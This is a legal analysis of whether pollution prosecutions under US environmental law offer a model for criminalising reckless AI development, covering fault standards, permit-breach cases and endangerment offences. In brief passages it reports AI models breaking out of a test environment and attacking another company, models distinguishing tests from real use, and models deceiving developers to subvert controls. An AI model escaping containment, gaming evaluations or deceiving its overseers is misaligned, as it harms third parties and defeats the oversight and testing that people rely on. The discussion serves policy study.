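# Criminal liability for reckless AI development: what pollution prosecutions suggest

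## Crime, fault and the two industries compared

If reckless AI development were a crime, a company or the people who run it could be prosecuted for training or releasing a dangerous AI system despite knowing of a serious risk. Governments have dealt with a similar problem in pollution law since the 1970s, prosecuting chemical makers, mine operators, waste dumpers and their managers under several standards of fault for dangers that arose in the course of ordinary business. How much of that experience applies to AI depends partly on what "crime" and "fault" mean in law, and partly on how closely training an AI model resembles running a factory.

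### Three ways to enforce a rule

A government that catches a factory breaking a pollution rule can respond in three ways. The regulator can act alone by sending a notice of violation or an order to comply. The government can also sue in civil court or bring a criminal charge. The comparison below follows *Basic Information on Enforcement*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

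| | Administrative | Civil | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The agency | A court, unless the parties settle | A court, after a trial or a guilty plea |
| Fault required | None | None | Usually some awareness of the facts |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Typical result | Order to comply, sometimes with a penalty | Penalty, order to repair or install equipment | Fine, compensation, prison for individuals |

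The EPA sees prison as the main difference between criminal enforcement and the other kinds. A conviction also carries stigma because it establishes that a company broke the law, whereas a company can settle a civil case without admitting that it did. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on crime and generative AI, describes criminal law as dealing with conduct that society considers morally blameworthy, which is why it mostly excludes accidents. The standard of proof is higher for the same reason, since a 51 per cent chance of having the facts right is not enough to justify locking someone up and calling him a criminal.

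### The ladder of fault

A crime normally requires a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. Foster (2021), in *Mens Rea*, a survey for the US Congress, reports that a federal commission once counted 78 different terms for this state of mind in the main federal criminal code alone. Most American lawyers now use the categories of the Model Penal Code, a model statute that legal scholars published in 1962 and many states have copied in whole or part. It has five levels: purpose (or intent), knowledge, recklessness, negligence and strict liability. Splitting negligence into ordinary and gross makes six.

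A hypothetical spill shows the differences. A metal-plating works keeps spent acid in a tank beside a river, and one night the tank empties into the water. In every version of this example, the same amount of acid kills the same fish, and only the manager's part in the spill changes.

Under strict liability, the prosecution has to prove only that the acid reached the river, so the manager is guilty even if he did everything right. It makes no difference that a reputable supplier made the valve, an inspector passed it last week, and the flaw was hidden inside the metal.

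Now suppose the manager forgot an inspection that was due last month. He was negligent whether or not he noticed the risk, because a reasonable manager would have remembered. Gross negligence is a more extreme form of the same failing, as when nobody has looked at the valve for three years and rust has run down the tank to the ground, yet the manager still hasn't thought that the valve might fail.

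A manager is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", as the Model Penal Code puts it. For example, an engineer might warn a plant manager in a memo that a valve may well not last the winter. Replacing it would stop the line for two days, so the manager reads the memo and decides to take the risk. Without the memo, a prosecutor with no other proof of what the manager knew would probably have to argue gross negligence instead, even though the condition of the tank and the harm to the fish would be the same.

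If the manager sees the valve pouring acid into the river and keeps the line running, he acts with knowledge, even if he wishes the acid would stay in the tank. The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* defines knowledge of a harmful result as awareness that it is "practically certain to follow from his conduct". The difference between recklessness and knowledge is therefore mostly one of probability. At the highest level of fault, intent, the manager opens the valve himself because a waste contractor charges more than he wants to pay.

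In *Borden v. United States* (2021, reproduced by FindLaw), the US Supreme Court ranked the top four mental states in the same order, from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The Model Penal Code rarely bases punishment on ordinary carelessness, because it defines negligence as a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, which amounts to gross negligence. Federal crimes of negligence are rare, but Foster gives water pollution as an exception.

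Strict liability is a different kind of exception. When a criminal statute doesn't specify a state of mind, American courts usually presume that Congress meant to require some proof of one. They relax this presumption for public welfare offences, which are regulatory crimes involving dangerous goods or activities. They consider, among other things, whether the defendant could have found out the facts and how severe the penalty is. Judges may therefore resist a statute that imposes long prison terms without proof of fault.

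Fault attaches to each part of an offence separately. A manager can know that acid is entering the river but be merely negligent about the swimmer a mile downstream. A "knowing violation" of pollution law, as the EPA uses the phrase, requires the polluter to know the facts that make up the violation, but not to know the law or foresee that anyone will get hurt. This matters for AI because developers always train their models deliberately. A charge of reckless training therefore concerns a result of the training, and it means little until someone specifies which result.

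### How pollution became a crime

Congress first made pollution a federal crime in 1899, with shipping in mind. The Refuse Act made it a misdemeanour to throw or discharge refuse into navigable waters without a permit, and liability was strict. When public concern about dirty air and water rose in the late 1960s, the Act was still federal officials' only effective tool, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Historical Development Of Environmental Criminal Law*.

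The Clean Air Act of 1970 added criminal penalties that prosecutors could hardly use. Four defence lawyers, two of whom had run the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, give two reasons in *Criminal Enforcement of Environmental Laws* (Cooney, Starr and colleagues, 1995). First, Congress had not built the act on permits, so nobody could say precisely what a given plant had to do. Second, plants did not have to keep or file many records that an official might check. In 1972 Congress tied criminal liability for water pollution to permits, making it a misdemeanour to discharge pollutants, negligently or wilfully, without a permit or in breach of one. Cooney and colleagues call the tie to permits "the crucial breakthrough".

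Even so, few cases followed. Agencies needed years to write the permits, and federal investigators preferred to spend their time on felonies, crimes that carry more than a year in prison. The exceptions involved gross pollution. After Allied Chemical contaminated the James River in Virginia with the pesticide Kepone in 1975, prosecutors charged both the company and individuals.

Two changes turned the statutes into a programme of prosecution. Congress raised the penalties, creating felonies for hazardous waste in 1980, for water pollution in 1987 and for air pollution in 1990, when it also moved air pollution onto a permit system. The government also hired specialists. In the late 1970s the Justice Department had turned down nearly 60 per cent of the criminal cases the EPA sent it, many of them because they were poorly investigated. The EPA's first experienced criminal investigators started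 work in October 1982. A month later the Justice Department set up a unit of three lawyers who worked only on environmental crime. The unit became a separate section in 1987 and had 28 lawyers by 1992.

Between October 1982 and April 1995, by Cooney and colleagues' count, the department convicted 334 organisations and 740 individuals. Courts imposed 561 years of prison, about nine months per convicted person, and $297 million in criminal penalties. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill alone accounts for $125 million of that, and the remainder comes to roughly $160,000 per convicted defendant. These figures measure enforcement activity, not whether the rivers got cleaner. Enforcement was also slow to develop, since the modern criminal provisions date from 1970 and for twelve years hardly anyone had the job of enforcing them.

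### What an AI developer does

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model is a very large array of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. No engineer chooses the weights. Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the developer starts with weights set more or less at random, feeds in a piece of text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one, and uses an algorithm to adjust the weights so that the next guess is slightly better. The developer repeats this over a large part of the text on the internet.

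This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. The resulting model can continue a text but do little else. In post-training, the developer rewards the model for good outputs and penalises bad ones, which teaches it to follow instructions, solve hard problems and refuse certain requests. Developers also connect models to software tools so they can search the web, write and run programs, and pursue a task over many steps. The finished product works, often very well, but even its makers cannot tell from the weights what it will do.

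Deployment means putting the model to use. Most frontier developers keep the weights on their own machines and let customers send in requests, so they can watch for abuse and cut people off. Some publish the weights, and then nobody can recall them. A developer can also deploy a model internally for the company's own work, where outsiders can see little. A crime of reckless training would apply before any of this. Whether a crime of reckless deployment covered internal use would depend on how it was drafted.

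The two main dangers are misuse and systems acting outside human control. A model that understands virology can help someone make a weapon, and Ramakrishnan notes that in June 2026 OpenAI reported a model capable of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Anthropic held back a model the same spring because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The immediate damage was limited. The *International AI Safety Report*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, had judged that systems at that time could not cause a full loss of control, meaning one with no clear way to regain it.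 The July attack may not meet that definition, but it suggests that the judgement is out of date.

The attack alone does not place anyone on a rung of the ladder. That depends on what OpenAI's staff believed about the test environment beforehand, and whether anyone had written the equivalent of the engineer's memo. Because the attack happened during a test, a crime limited to releasing models to the public would not cover it.

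### How alike are they?

People compare the two industries because their economic incentives are similar. A polluter keeps the money it saves by skipping treatment, and the people downstream bear the risk. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Prosecution Of Federal Pollution Crimes* explains that Congress added criminal penalties to the pollution statutes because compliance was expensive and illegal shortcuts were tempting. AI developers face a similar temptation, though they would mainly save time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the pace of development creates pressure to put speed ahead of managing risk.

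In both industries, the firm also holds most of the evidence. Factories measure and report their own discharges, and Cooney and colleagues say that enforcement agencies cannot police the field alone. Agencies seem to depend even more on firms for evidence about AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which proposes compulsory audits of AI developers, argues that the secrecy of development makes it difficult or impossible to judge whether companies' reported safety measures really reduce the main risks.

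An inspector who distrusts a factory's figures can test water from the river, but most of the computer logs that matter in an AI investigation are on the developer's own machines. A good log may reveal more than a water sample, since it can record each step in order, but an outside investigator would need access to it. A danger that has not yet caused harm leaves no evidence outside the company. Even after an attack, the victim may not know who caused it. Hugging Face could see that it had been attacked, and went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

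Arceneaux (1993), in *Potential Criminal Liability in the Coal Fields under the Clean Water Act*, describes how a water permit sets "effluent limits", the amount of pollution that a particular company may put into a particular stream, based on the state of the stream and on what treatment technology can achieve. To prove a breach, a prosecutor compares the company's discharge with its limit. AI has no accepted unit of danger. The obvious candidate is compute, the quantity of calculation that goes into training, but the World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) notes that "compute is not harm". Tests of what a model can do come closer to measuring danger, but results before release do not reliably predict behaviour afterwards, and models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. Regulators had to invent measured limits for pollution too,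 and the Clean Air Act of 1970 was nearly unenforceable because it lacked them. It is unclear whether regulators could invent something comparable for AI.

The hardest difference is in how well people understand what causes the harm. Chemists know what acid does to fish, but people who deploy an AI system can foresee that it might cause harm without being able to predict how. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez (2024) call this a negligence dilemma in *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems*, written for the Council of Europe. Excusing these people for that reason would leave nobody responsible, but holding them liable for every harm because some harm was foreseeable would amount to strict liability. According to Just Security, the unpredictability arguably protects developers where the law requires knowledge or wilfulness.

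Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez reject the excuse. They argue that a zoo director who lets a tiger out cannot plead that tigers are uncontrollable, since that is why they are caged. They suggest that governments might limit criminal liability to developers and users who fall short of the state of the art or fail to take reasonable measures against the risk. That seems sensible, but the danger of a tiger is well known, while a developer about to release a model may have only its own imperfect tests for judging whether the model is dangerous.

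## Negligence, knowledge and the breach of a permit

American courts have long dealt with defendants who did not know, or claimed not to know, what they were releasing or how much of it the law allowed. Most of the leading cases arose under the Clean Water Act, the 1972 law that tied water pollution crimes to permits. They show that a prosecutor may have to prove little awareness to send a manager to prison, though some judges have required more.

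### Two tiers and a missing one

Since 1987 the act has distinguished between negligent and knowing illegal discharges. The EPA's *Criminal Provisions Water Pollution* lists separate penalties for each, which the act raises for repeat offenders.

| | Negligent violation | Knowing violation |
|---|---|---|
| Class of crime | Misdemeanour | Felony |
| First conviction | $2,500 to $25,000 per day of violation, up to 1 year in prison, or both | $5,000 to $50,000 per day of violation, up to 3 years in prison, or both |
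| Later convictions | Up to $50,000 per day, up to 2 years, or both | Up to $100,000 per day, up to 6 years, or both |

Even negligence, the lower tier, can lead to years in prison, because a judge may impose consecutive terms for several counts. James Hong, who controlled a company that discharged poorly filtered wastewater, received 36 months for negligence alone.

Neither tier is based on recklessness. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws* (2026) lists only negligence, knowledge and wilfulness as the mental states that pollution statutes punish. The plant manager who read the engineer's memo and took a chance on the valve therefore fits neither tier well. He did not know that acid was entering the river, so a prosecutor would probably have to charge him with negligence, the same misdemeanour that a manager who forgot an inspection would face.

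Prosecutors do seem to charge recklessness as negligence. *Criminal Negligence Prosecutions Under the Federal Clean Water Act* (Solow and Sarachan, 2002) reviews every such federal case from 1987 to 2000. Solow and Sarachan, who had both run the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, use "gross negligence" for cases in which employees disregarded a known risk that a discharge was likely. That is close to the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness. Their example is an Indiana maker of car lights that released over 1.5 million gallons of industrial wastewater and killed more than 100 tons of fish along 40 miles of river. Prosecutors alleged that employees had cut back treatment of the wastewater, failed to test it, and then discharged it on ten occasions. The company pleaded guilty to seven counts of negligence. A crime of reckless AI development would therefore punish a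 state of mind that federal water law does not treat as a separate tier.

### Hanousek: ordinary carelessness

Edward Hanousek was roadmaster of a railway that runs from Skagway, Alaska, into Canada. In 1994 he took over a project to quarry rock beside the track, on an embankment 200 feet above the Skagway River. A high-pressure oil pipeline ran within a few feet of the rails. Before he took charge, the contractor had covered about 300 feet of the pipeline with railway ties, sand and gravel, which was the customary precaution. Under Hanousek, the only protection added along the 1,000-foot site was a movable platform for the backhoe.

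One evening that October, the backhoe operator drove off the platform to sweep fallen rocks from the track and struck the pipe. Between 1,000 and 5,000 gallons of heating oil ran into the river over many days. Hanousek was not there when the pipe was hit, but a jury convicted him of negligently discharging oil. The judge gave him six months in prison, six months in a halfway house, six months of supervised release and a $5,000 fine.

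Hanousek's lawyers wanted the judge to define negligence as a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. The judge instead told the jury that "the failure to use reasonable care" was enough. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with the judge in *United States v. Hanousek* (1999). Congress had written "negligently" without qualification, but had used "gross negligence" in another part of the same act to raise civil penalties. The appeals judges inferred that Congress would have specified gross negligence here too if it had meant to require it. They also rejected Hanousek's complaint that he was being punished for the backhoe operator's mistake, because the jury had to find that he himself was careless. The prosecution's case was that he had left the pipe unprotected.

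The Tenth Circuit (2005) also adopted an ordinary negligence standard, in the case of a man who had polluted the Colorado River. The trial judge had acquitted him because prosecutors had not shown that he knew where the pollutant would end up. The appeals court reinstated his conviction.

Hanousek's jurors could compare his conduct with the usual precaution, which the contractor had already taken on the first 300 feet. Jurors trying an AI developer for carelessness would have less to compare against. If the company ran two weeks of safety tests, they might have to decide whether a reasonable company would have run four.

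### Weitzenhoff and Hopkins: ignorance of the permit

Michael Weitzenhoff and Thomas Mariani managed a sewage treatment plant in East Honolulu, near a popular surfing beach. Their permit let the plant put an average of 976 pounds of suspended solids a day into the ocean. In 1988 sludge began to build up faster than the plant could handle it. The managers could have paid to have it hauled away, as they had before, but they told two employees to pump it into the ocean through a pipe that bypassed the plant's sampling equipment. The employees did this about 40 times in fourteen months, mostly at night, and released some 436,000 pounds of solids. When lifeguards complained about sewage, the managers told health inspectors that nothing was wrong.

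At trial the two men admitted the dumping but said they thought the permit allowed it. The judge told the jury that this didn't matter, since the government did not have to prove that they knew their acts were unlawful. The jury convicted them on six of 31 counts. Weitzenhoff got 21 months in prison and Mariani 33, partly because the judge found that Mariani had lied on the stand. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in *United States v. Weitzenhoff* (1993). Under the court's reading, a person "knowingly violates" a permit if he knowingly discharges a pollutant and the discharge breaches the permit, even if he doesn't know what the permit requires or that it exists.

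The federal appeals court that covers Connecticut reached the same result two years later. According to *Hopkins v. United States*, a Department of Justice brief opposing further appeal, Robert Hopkins was vice-president for manufacturing at a company whose plating process left zinc in its wastewater. No sample could contain more than 2 milligrams of zinc per litre, and the company had to send one sample a week to an outside laboratory. When a sample showed more than 1 milligram, Hopkins had employees throw it away and take another the next day. If that one was also too high, he often had them dilute it with tap water or run it through a coffee filter. One employee testified that such tampering happened about 40 per cent of the time. Hopkins then signed monthly reports certifying the results as accurate. He was sentenced to 21 months in prison and fined $7,500.

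Both juries would very likely have convicted even if the judge had required proof that the defendants knew they were breaking the rules. People who think their discharges are legal don't usually make them at night or filter the samples. The rulings matter more for a later defendant who has misread the permit.

### Ahmad: water or gasoline

Attique Ahmad owned a petrol station in Conroe, Texas, where water had leaked into an underground fuel tank. A testing company offered to empty it for a fee. An employee of the company testified that when she warned Ahmad it would be dangerous and illegal to do the job himself, he replied, "Well, if I don't get caught, what then?" He rented a pump and discharged 5,220 gallons of liquid into the street and a manhole, about 4,690 of them gasoline. Some reached a creek and some the city's sewage plant. Firefighters feared an explosion at the plant and ordered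 two schools evacuated.

Ahmad said in his defence that he thought he was pumping out water. The jury convicted him on two counts of knowing violation, but the judge's instructions had applied the word "knowingly" only to the act of discharging, so the jury could convict him even if it believed him. In *United States v. Ahmad* (1996), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, threw out both convictions and sent the case back for a possible retrial. It held that the knowledge requirement applies to every element of the offence except those that merely establish federal jurisdiction. It also ruled that the jury should have had the option of convicting Ahmad of negligence.

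The results in Ahmad and Weitzenhoff can be reconciled, although lawyers often contrast them. Ahmad claimed a mistake of fact, while any mistake Weitzenhoff made was about the law. Even in *International Minerals* (1971), on which the Ninth Circuit relied in Weitzenhoff, the Supreme Court remarked that someone who shipped acid in the good-faith belief that it was distilled water would not be guilty. The harder cases fall between the two, such as that of an operator who knows he is discharging zinc but honestly believes that the concentration is below the limit. The decision in Weitzenhoff suggests that he is guilty of a felony, but he could argue from Ahmad that he is not.

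An AI developer would usually be in this middle position, since it trains its model deliberately but may not know whether the model can, for example, guide a novice through making a pathogen. If Congress made it a crime to "knowingly violate" a limit on dangerous capabilities, a court that followed Weitzenhoff might require proof only that the company knew it was training or releasing the model. Under Ahmad, prosecutors would have to prove that somebody at the company knew the model had the dangerous capability.

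### The argument over public welfare offences

Behind these rulings is the doctrine of public welfare offences. Applied to water pollution, the argument for accepting less proof of fault has four premises:

1. Some materials are so plainly dangerous that anyone who handles them should expect strict regulation.
2. A person who knows he is handling such a material can fairly be left to find out the rules and follow them.
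3. When Congress regulates these materials to protect the public, judges should not require proof of more awareness than the statute does.
4. Sewage, oil and industrial waste are materials of this kind.

Prosecutors therefore need to prove only that the defendant knew what he was handling or, for a negligence charge, that he was careless with it.

Judge Kleinfeld made the fullest attack when he dissented, with four colleagues, from the Ninth Circuit's refusal to rehear Weitzenhoff. He pointed out that everyone who runs a sewage plant knows that it discharges sewage, which is lawful within the permit and protects the city from disease. Knowledge of the discharge therefore does not distinguish a guilty manager from an innocent one, and a rule based on it would "deter people from working in sewer plants". The same objection would apply to AI, since thousands of engineers knowingly train models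 every day and most of the models do little harm.

The Fifth Circuit disputed the premise about danger. Two years before Ahmad, in *Staples*, the Supreme Court had required proof that the owner of a machine gun knew it was one, and gasoline is surely no more dangerous than a machine gun. The Ninth Circuit answered that Americans have a long tradition of owning guns, and half of all households have one, so owning a gun does not put people on notice in the way that dumping sewage does. That distinction probably helps a prosecutor of frontier developers, because few companies train the most capable models and those that do have publicly discussed the risks for years.

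On the second premise, Kleinfeld noted that water permits are hard to understand. The judges who decided Weitzenhoff replied that managers who wanted to obey the law would have asked the authorities. This seems a fair reply to a permit holder, but it works less well against Hanousek, who held no permit and whose job was to run a railway. The court in his case still thought it enough that he knew about the pipeline and did not deny knowing the danger.

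The third premise is the weakest. The statute punishes anyone who "knowingly violates" a permit condition, which in ordinary English describes someone who knows he is violating it. Kleinfeld asked why Congress would make a negligent breach a misdemeanour but a breach that was neither negligent nor knowing a felony. The courts' best answer is that in 1987 Congress replaced the word "willfully" with "knowingly", apparently to make convictions easier. The penalties are also a problem for the premise. The early public welfare offences carried fines or short jail terms, and in the Fifth Circuit's view a felony with years in prison does not belong among them unless Congress clearly says so.

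Kleinfeld's reading of the text seems stronger, but the facts were awkward for him. He conceded that the two managers were "literally 'midnight dumpers'". He also calculated that the plant had exceeded its allowance by only 6 per cent, but that figure seems to count only the secret sludge and omit the treated sewage the plant was also discharging in those months.

Solow and Sarachan report that some defence lawyers, judges and academics have long thought the "knowing" standard already gives prosecutors too much discretion. *Simple Negligence and Clean Water Act Criminal Liability* (Bloomberg Law, 2010), a practitioner's article, urged Congress to "fix" the negligence standard because at worst it makes simple carelessness a crime.

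The usual reply is that prosecutors rarely use the full reach of the law. Solow and Sarachan found that only 86 of 1,350 federal pollution prosecutions between 1987 and 1997 included a charge of negligence under the Clean Water Act, and most of those 86 involved serious harm, a plea bargain or accompanying felonies. Prosecutors tend to add strict-liability charges to other charges. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, for example, Exxon's shipping company pleaded guilty to a negligence charge and to a strict-liability charge under the Refuse Act.

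Hanousek's own case shows the limits of this reassurance. Solow and Sarachan, who ran the environmental crimes section when he was prosecuted, explain that the government saw the case as criminal because it believed he had helped hide the size of the spill. The jury acquitted him of that, but he still went to prison for carelessness, which by their account would not normally have led to a prosecution.

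### The 2025 executive order

President Trump has since made part of the defence bar's position federal policy. The White House's *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations* (2025), an executive order of 9 May, declares criminal enforcement of federal regulations "disfavored" and tells agencies to consider civil or administrative action for strict-liability offences. Under the order, prosecutors should concentrate on people who allegedly knew that their conduct was unlawful. New regulations that carry criminal penalties should state the required mental state for each element, which would prevent much of the confusion in Ahmad. A proposed regulation that creates a strict-liability crime must go through additional White House review.

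Trump also ordered agencies to list their criminal regulatory offences, and strongly discouraged enforcement of any they left out. The EPA published its list in May 2026. Liskow & Lewis' *EPA Releases Report on Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026) notes that the list includes offences under the Clean Water Act, so prosecutors can go on charging them. In *What the New Executive Order on "Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations" Means*, another law firm, Beveridge & Diamond, expects "fewer but more severe environmental prosecutions".

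The order has less force than a statute. It gives defendants no enforceable rights, does not change appeal court rulings or bind the states, and can be revoked by a later president. It also keeps more of the public welfare doctrine than its title suggests, because it treats prosecution as most appropriate for people who know the rule "or can be presumed to know" it and willingly choose not to comply. Under the order, agencies deciding whether to refer a case should consider whether the person had specialised knowledge of the industry, which frontier developers plainly have. A federal regulation that imposed strict criminal liability on them would conflict with the policy, but one that punished a knowing breach of clear conditions would fit it fairly well.

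### What a permit adds

Hanousek's jurors had to decide what a careful roadmaster would have done about a pipeline. The central question in the permit charge against Hopkins was whether the wastewater contained more than 2 milligrams of zinc per litre. A measured limit replaces an argument about reasonableness with a question of fact, and the company knows the limit in advance. The agency weighs the activity's benefits against its dangers when it sets the limit, so the jury does not have to do so after seeing the damage.

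Limits also produce evidence, because a company that has to measure its discharge and sign a report must either admit a breach or lie about it. Lying is a separate crime and much easier to explain to a jury. Wastewater Digest's *Texas laboratory executives plead guilty in wastewater data falsification case* describes two laboratory executives and a third defendant who admitted falsifying test results, or helping to, over about three years. Prosecutors said they had altered figures so that treatment plants appeared to comply with their permits. Tampering, such as diluting a sample, is deliberate, so it also helps to prove knowledge.

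These advantages fade when a permit relies on words instead of numbers. Weitzenhoff's permit allowed the plant to bypass treatment for "essential maintenance". A government witness said this covered only physical equipment, while a defence witness said it also covered the plant's biological process, including the microbes that digest the sewage. The trial judge let the jury decide between them. The Ninth Circuit held that he should have interpreted the permit himself, but upheld the convictions because it thought the dumping clearly breached the permit.

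In 2025 the Supreme Court struck down a vaguer kind of permit condition, which made San Francisco answerable for the quality of the water it discharged into, whatever the cause of a decline. SCOTUSblog's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency* reports the 5–4 ruling that the Clean Water Act gave the EPA no authority to impose such "end-result" terms. Justice Alito objected to them because a city that "punctiliously follows every specific requirement" could still face "crushing penalties", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules for San Francisco ocean discharges of polluted storm water* (2025). The ruling interprets one statute and does not govern AI. But an AI licence that required only that the model not contribute to a catastrophe would have the same defect, because the developer could not know in advance whether it was complying.

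### What could serve as the permit for AI

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that impose publishing, testing or reporting duties on AI developers. None of the three issues permits for training AI models, but a breach of one of these duties might serve the same role as a breach of a permit in pollution law. Breaches currently carry civil penalties or administrative fines.

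California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to follow California's text more closely. It will take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them intentionally or negligently up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

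| Duty | Where | What an investigator would compare | Precise enough to breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California; New York from 2027 | The company's website with the statutory list of contents | Yes |
| Publish a report by the day a new model is deployed | California | Date of the report with date of release | Yes |
| Notify the Commission within two weeks that a model meets the test for "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | EU | Computing records with date of the notice | Yes, for the computing threshold |
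| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | California; New York from 2027 | Date of discovery with date of the report | The deadline is, the definition less so |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | California | Public statements with internal records | Yes, if the records exist |
| Follow the published framework | California; New York from 2027 | Conduct with the company's own wording | Depends on the wording |
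| Assess and mitigate systemic risks, and keep adequate cybersecurity | EU | Conduct with expert opinion | Mostly not |

The computing thresholds look most like effluent limits, but passing one is not a violation. A developer that uses more than 10^26 operations only takes on more duties. The thresholds measure the amount of computation and don't limit what the resulting model can do.

The published framework is a better candidate for the equivalent of a permit. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it will identify catastrophic risks, what thresholds it will use and what it will do when a model reaches them, and then to comply with what it wrote. If a company promises not to deploy a model that scores above a certain level on a biology test without specified safeguards, that promise is close to a permit condition, and prosecutors could compare the model's score with it. But the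 company writes the condition itself. It can choose vague language, and it can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A factory can't rewrite the zinc limit in its water permit this way. Criminal penalties for breaking a framework would also give companies' lawyers a strong reason to remove specific numbers from it.

Reporting duties have firm deadlines, but their definitions may not cover every serious incident. SB 53's list of critical safety incidents includes a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke that behaviour and only with evidence that catastrophic risk materially increased. The known damage from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not include physical injury.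 OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that SB 53 did not require the company to report the attack, even though an outsider might think the state would want to hear about it.

The ban on false statements is probably the closest existing match for the charges that succeeded against Hopkins. Jurors will readily understand the wrong if a company publishes a reassuring account of a test while its own records show the opposite. California excludes statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest error in a difficult evaluation should not violate the ban.

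The EU goes furthest in requiring developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce the risks. These duties bear most directly on danger, but they are also the least precise. Developers must evaluate models with standardised protocols that reflect "the state of the art", and must keep an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice fills in some of the detail, including deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting different kinds of serious incident, but it lets companies define, within general criteria, how much risk is acceptable. A company that skipped evaluation would clearly be in breach. If a company ran some tests but missed something, the question would again be what a reasonable developer would have done, and there would be far less settled practice to guide the answer than Hanousek's jurors had.

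## Punishing danger before harm occurs

A person commits an endangerment offence by creating a danger, even if nobody gets hurt. Breaking a reporting rule is different, because a developer can publish a safety report a day late without putting anyone at risk, or meet every deadline and still release a dangerous model. Endangerment offences seem well suited to AI, since convicting someone after a catastrophe would do little for the victims. But lawmakers have to decide how much danger is enough to convict someone, and American judges have given different answers in pollution cases.

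### Concrete and abstract danger

Criminal lawyers, especially in continental Europe, distinguish between concrete and abstract danger. To prove a concrete danger offence, a prosecutor must show that the defendant put someone at risk on a particular occasion. An abstract danger offence requires only that the defendant did something lawmakers consider risky in general. Drink-driving is an abstract danger offence, since a drunk driver is guilty even on an empty road. If he drives onto the pavement and a pedestrian has to jump clear, he has created a concrete danger as well.

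Most permit offences rest on abstract danger. Prosecutors of Weitzenhoff and Mariani had to prove that sludge went into the ocean in breach of the permit, but not that it could have made any particular surfer ill. Babigian's *Medical Waste, A Loaded Gun on the Verge of Firing* quotes a defence of this approach that compares infectious waste to a loaded gun. According to that defence, New York makes it a felony to possess a loaded gun without a licence because it would be "ludicrous to have to follow criminals around until they shoot someone".

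The drawback of abstract danger offences is that they also cover people who endangered nobody. Concrete danger offences avoid this, but they require the prosecutor to prove a risk that may have left no evidence.

### Knowing endangerment

Congress has put a concrete danger offence, called knowing endangerment, into each of the three main American pollution statutes, starting in 1980 with the hazardous waste law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act. Cooney and colleagues describe six tiers of sanction in the Clean Water Act. Knowing endangerment is the highest, above the ordinary felony of a knowing violation.

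| | Hazardous waste (1980, rewritten 1984) | Water (1987) | Air (1990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defendant did | Knowingly handled hazardous waste in breach of the act | Knowingly breached a permit or another listed requirement | Knowingly released a listed hazardous substance into the outdoor air, unless a permit or emission standard allowed it |
| Danger | Imminent danger of death or serious bodily injury to another person | Same | Same |
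| Knowledge of the danger | Awareness or belief that the conduct was "substantially certain" to cause danger | Actual awareness or belief | Actual awareness or belief |
| Maximum for an individual, first conviction | 15 years, $250,000 or both | 15 years, $250,000 or both | 15 years, a fine under general federal law, or both |
| Maximum fine for an organisation, first conviction | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million per violation |

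A defendant can be convicted under the hazardous waste provision in the U.S. Code's *Federal enforcement* section even if nobody dies or falls ill. The provision defines serious bodily injury to include extreme pain, unconsciousness and the lasting loss of a limb, an organ or a mental faculty. An individual is responsible only for what he himself knew or believed, but jurors may infer his knowledge from circumstances, including any steps he took to avoid finding out. He has a defence if the person in danger consented and the danger was a foreseeable hazard of the job.

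Actual harm matters mainly at sentencing. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2010 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* sets a base offence level of 24 for knowing endangerment, which meant roughly four to five years in prison for a first offender. It suggests that judges may impose a longer sentence if someone dies or is seriously injured.

The air statute also has a lesser offence of negligent endangerment, with a maximum of one year in prison, but it has no offence of reckless endangerment between that and the felony. A manager who thinks there is a one in five chance that his plant will poison its neighbours with gas, and carries on, may therefore face either a misdemeanour that seems too light or a felony that prosecutors will struggle to prove.

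### What Congress removed in 1984

Under the 1980 hazardous waste provision, prosecutors had to prove that the defendant knew of the danger and acted with "unjustifiable and inexcusable disregard for human life". The maximum sentence was two years in prison, or five if he had shown "extreme indifference to human life". In 1984 Congress deleted both phrases and raised the maximum to 15 years.

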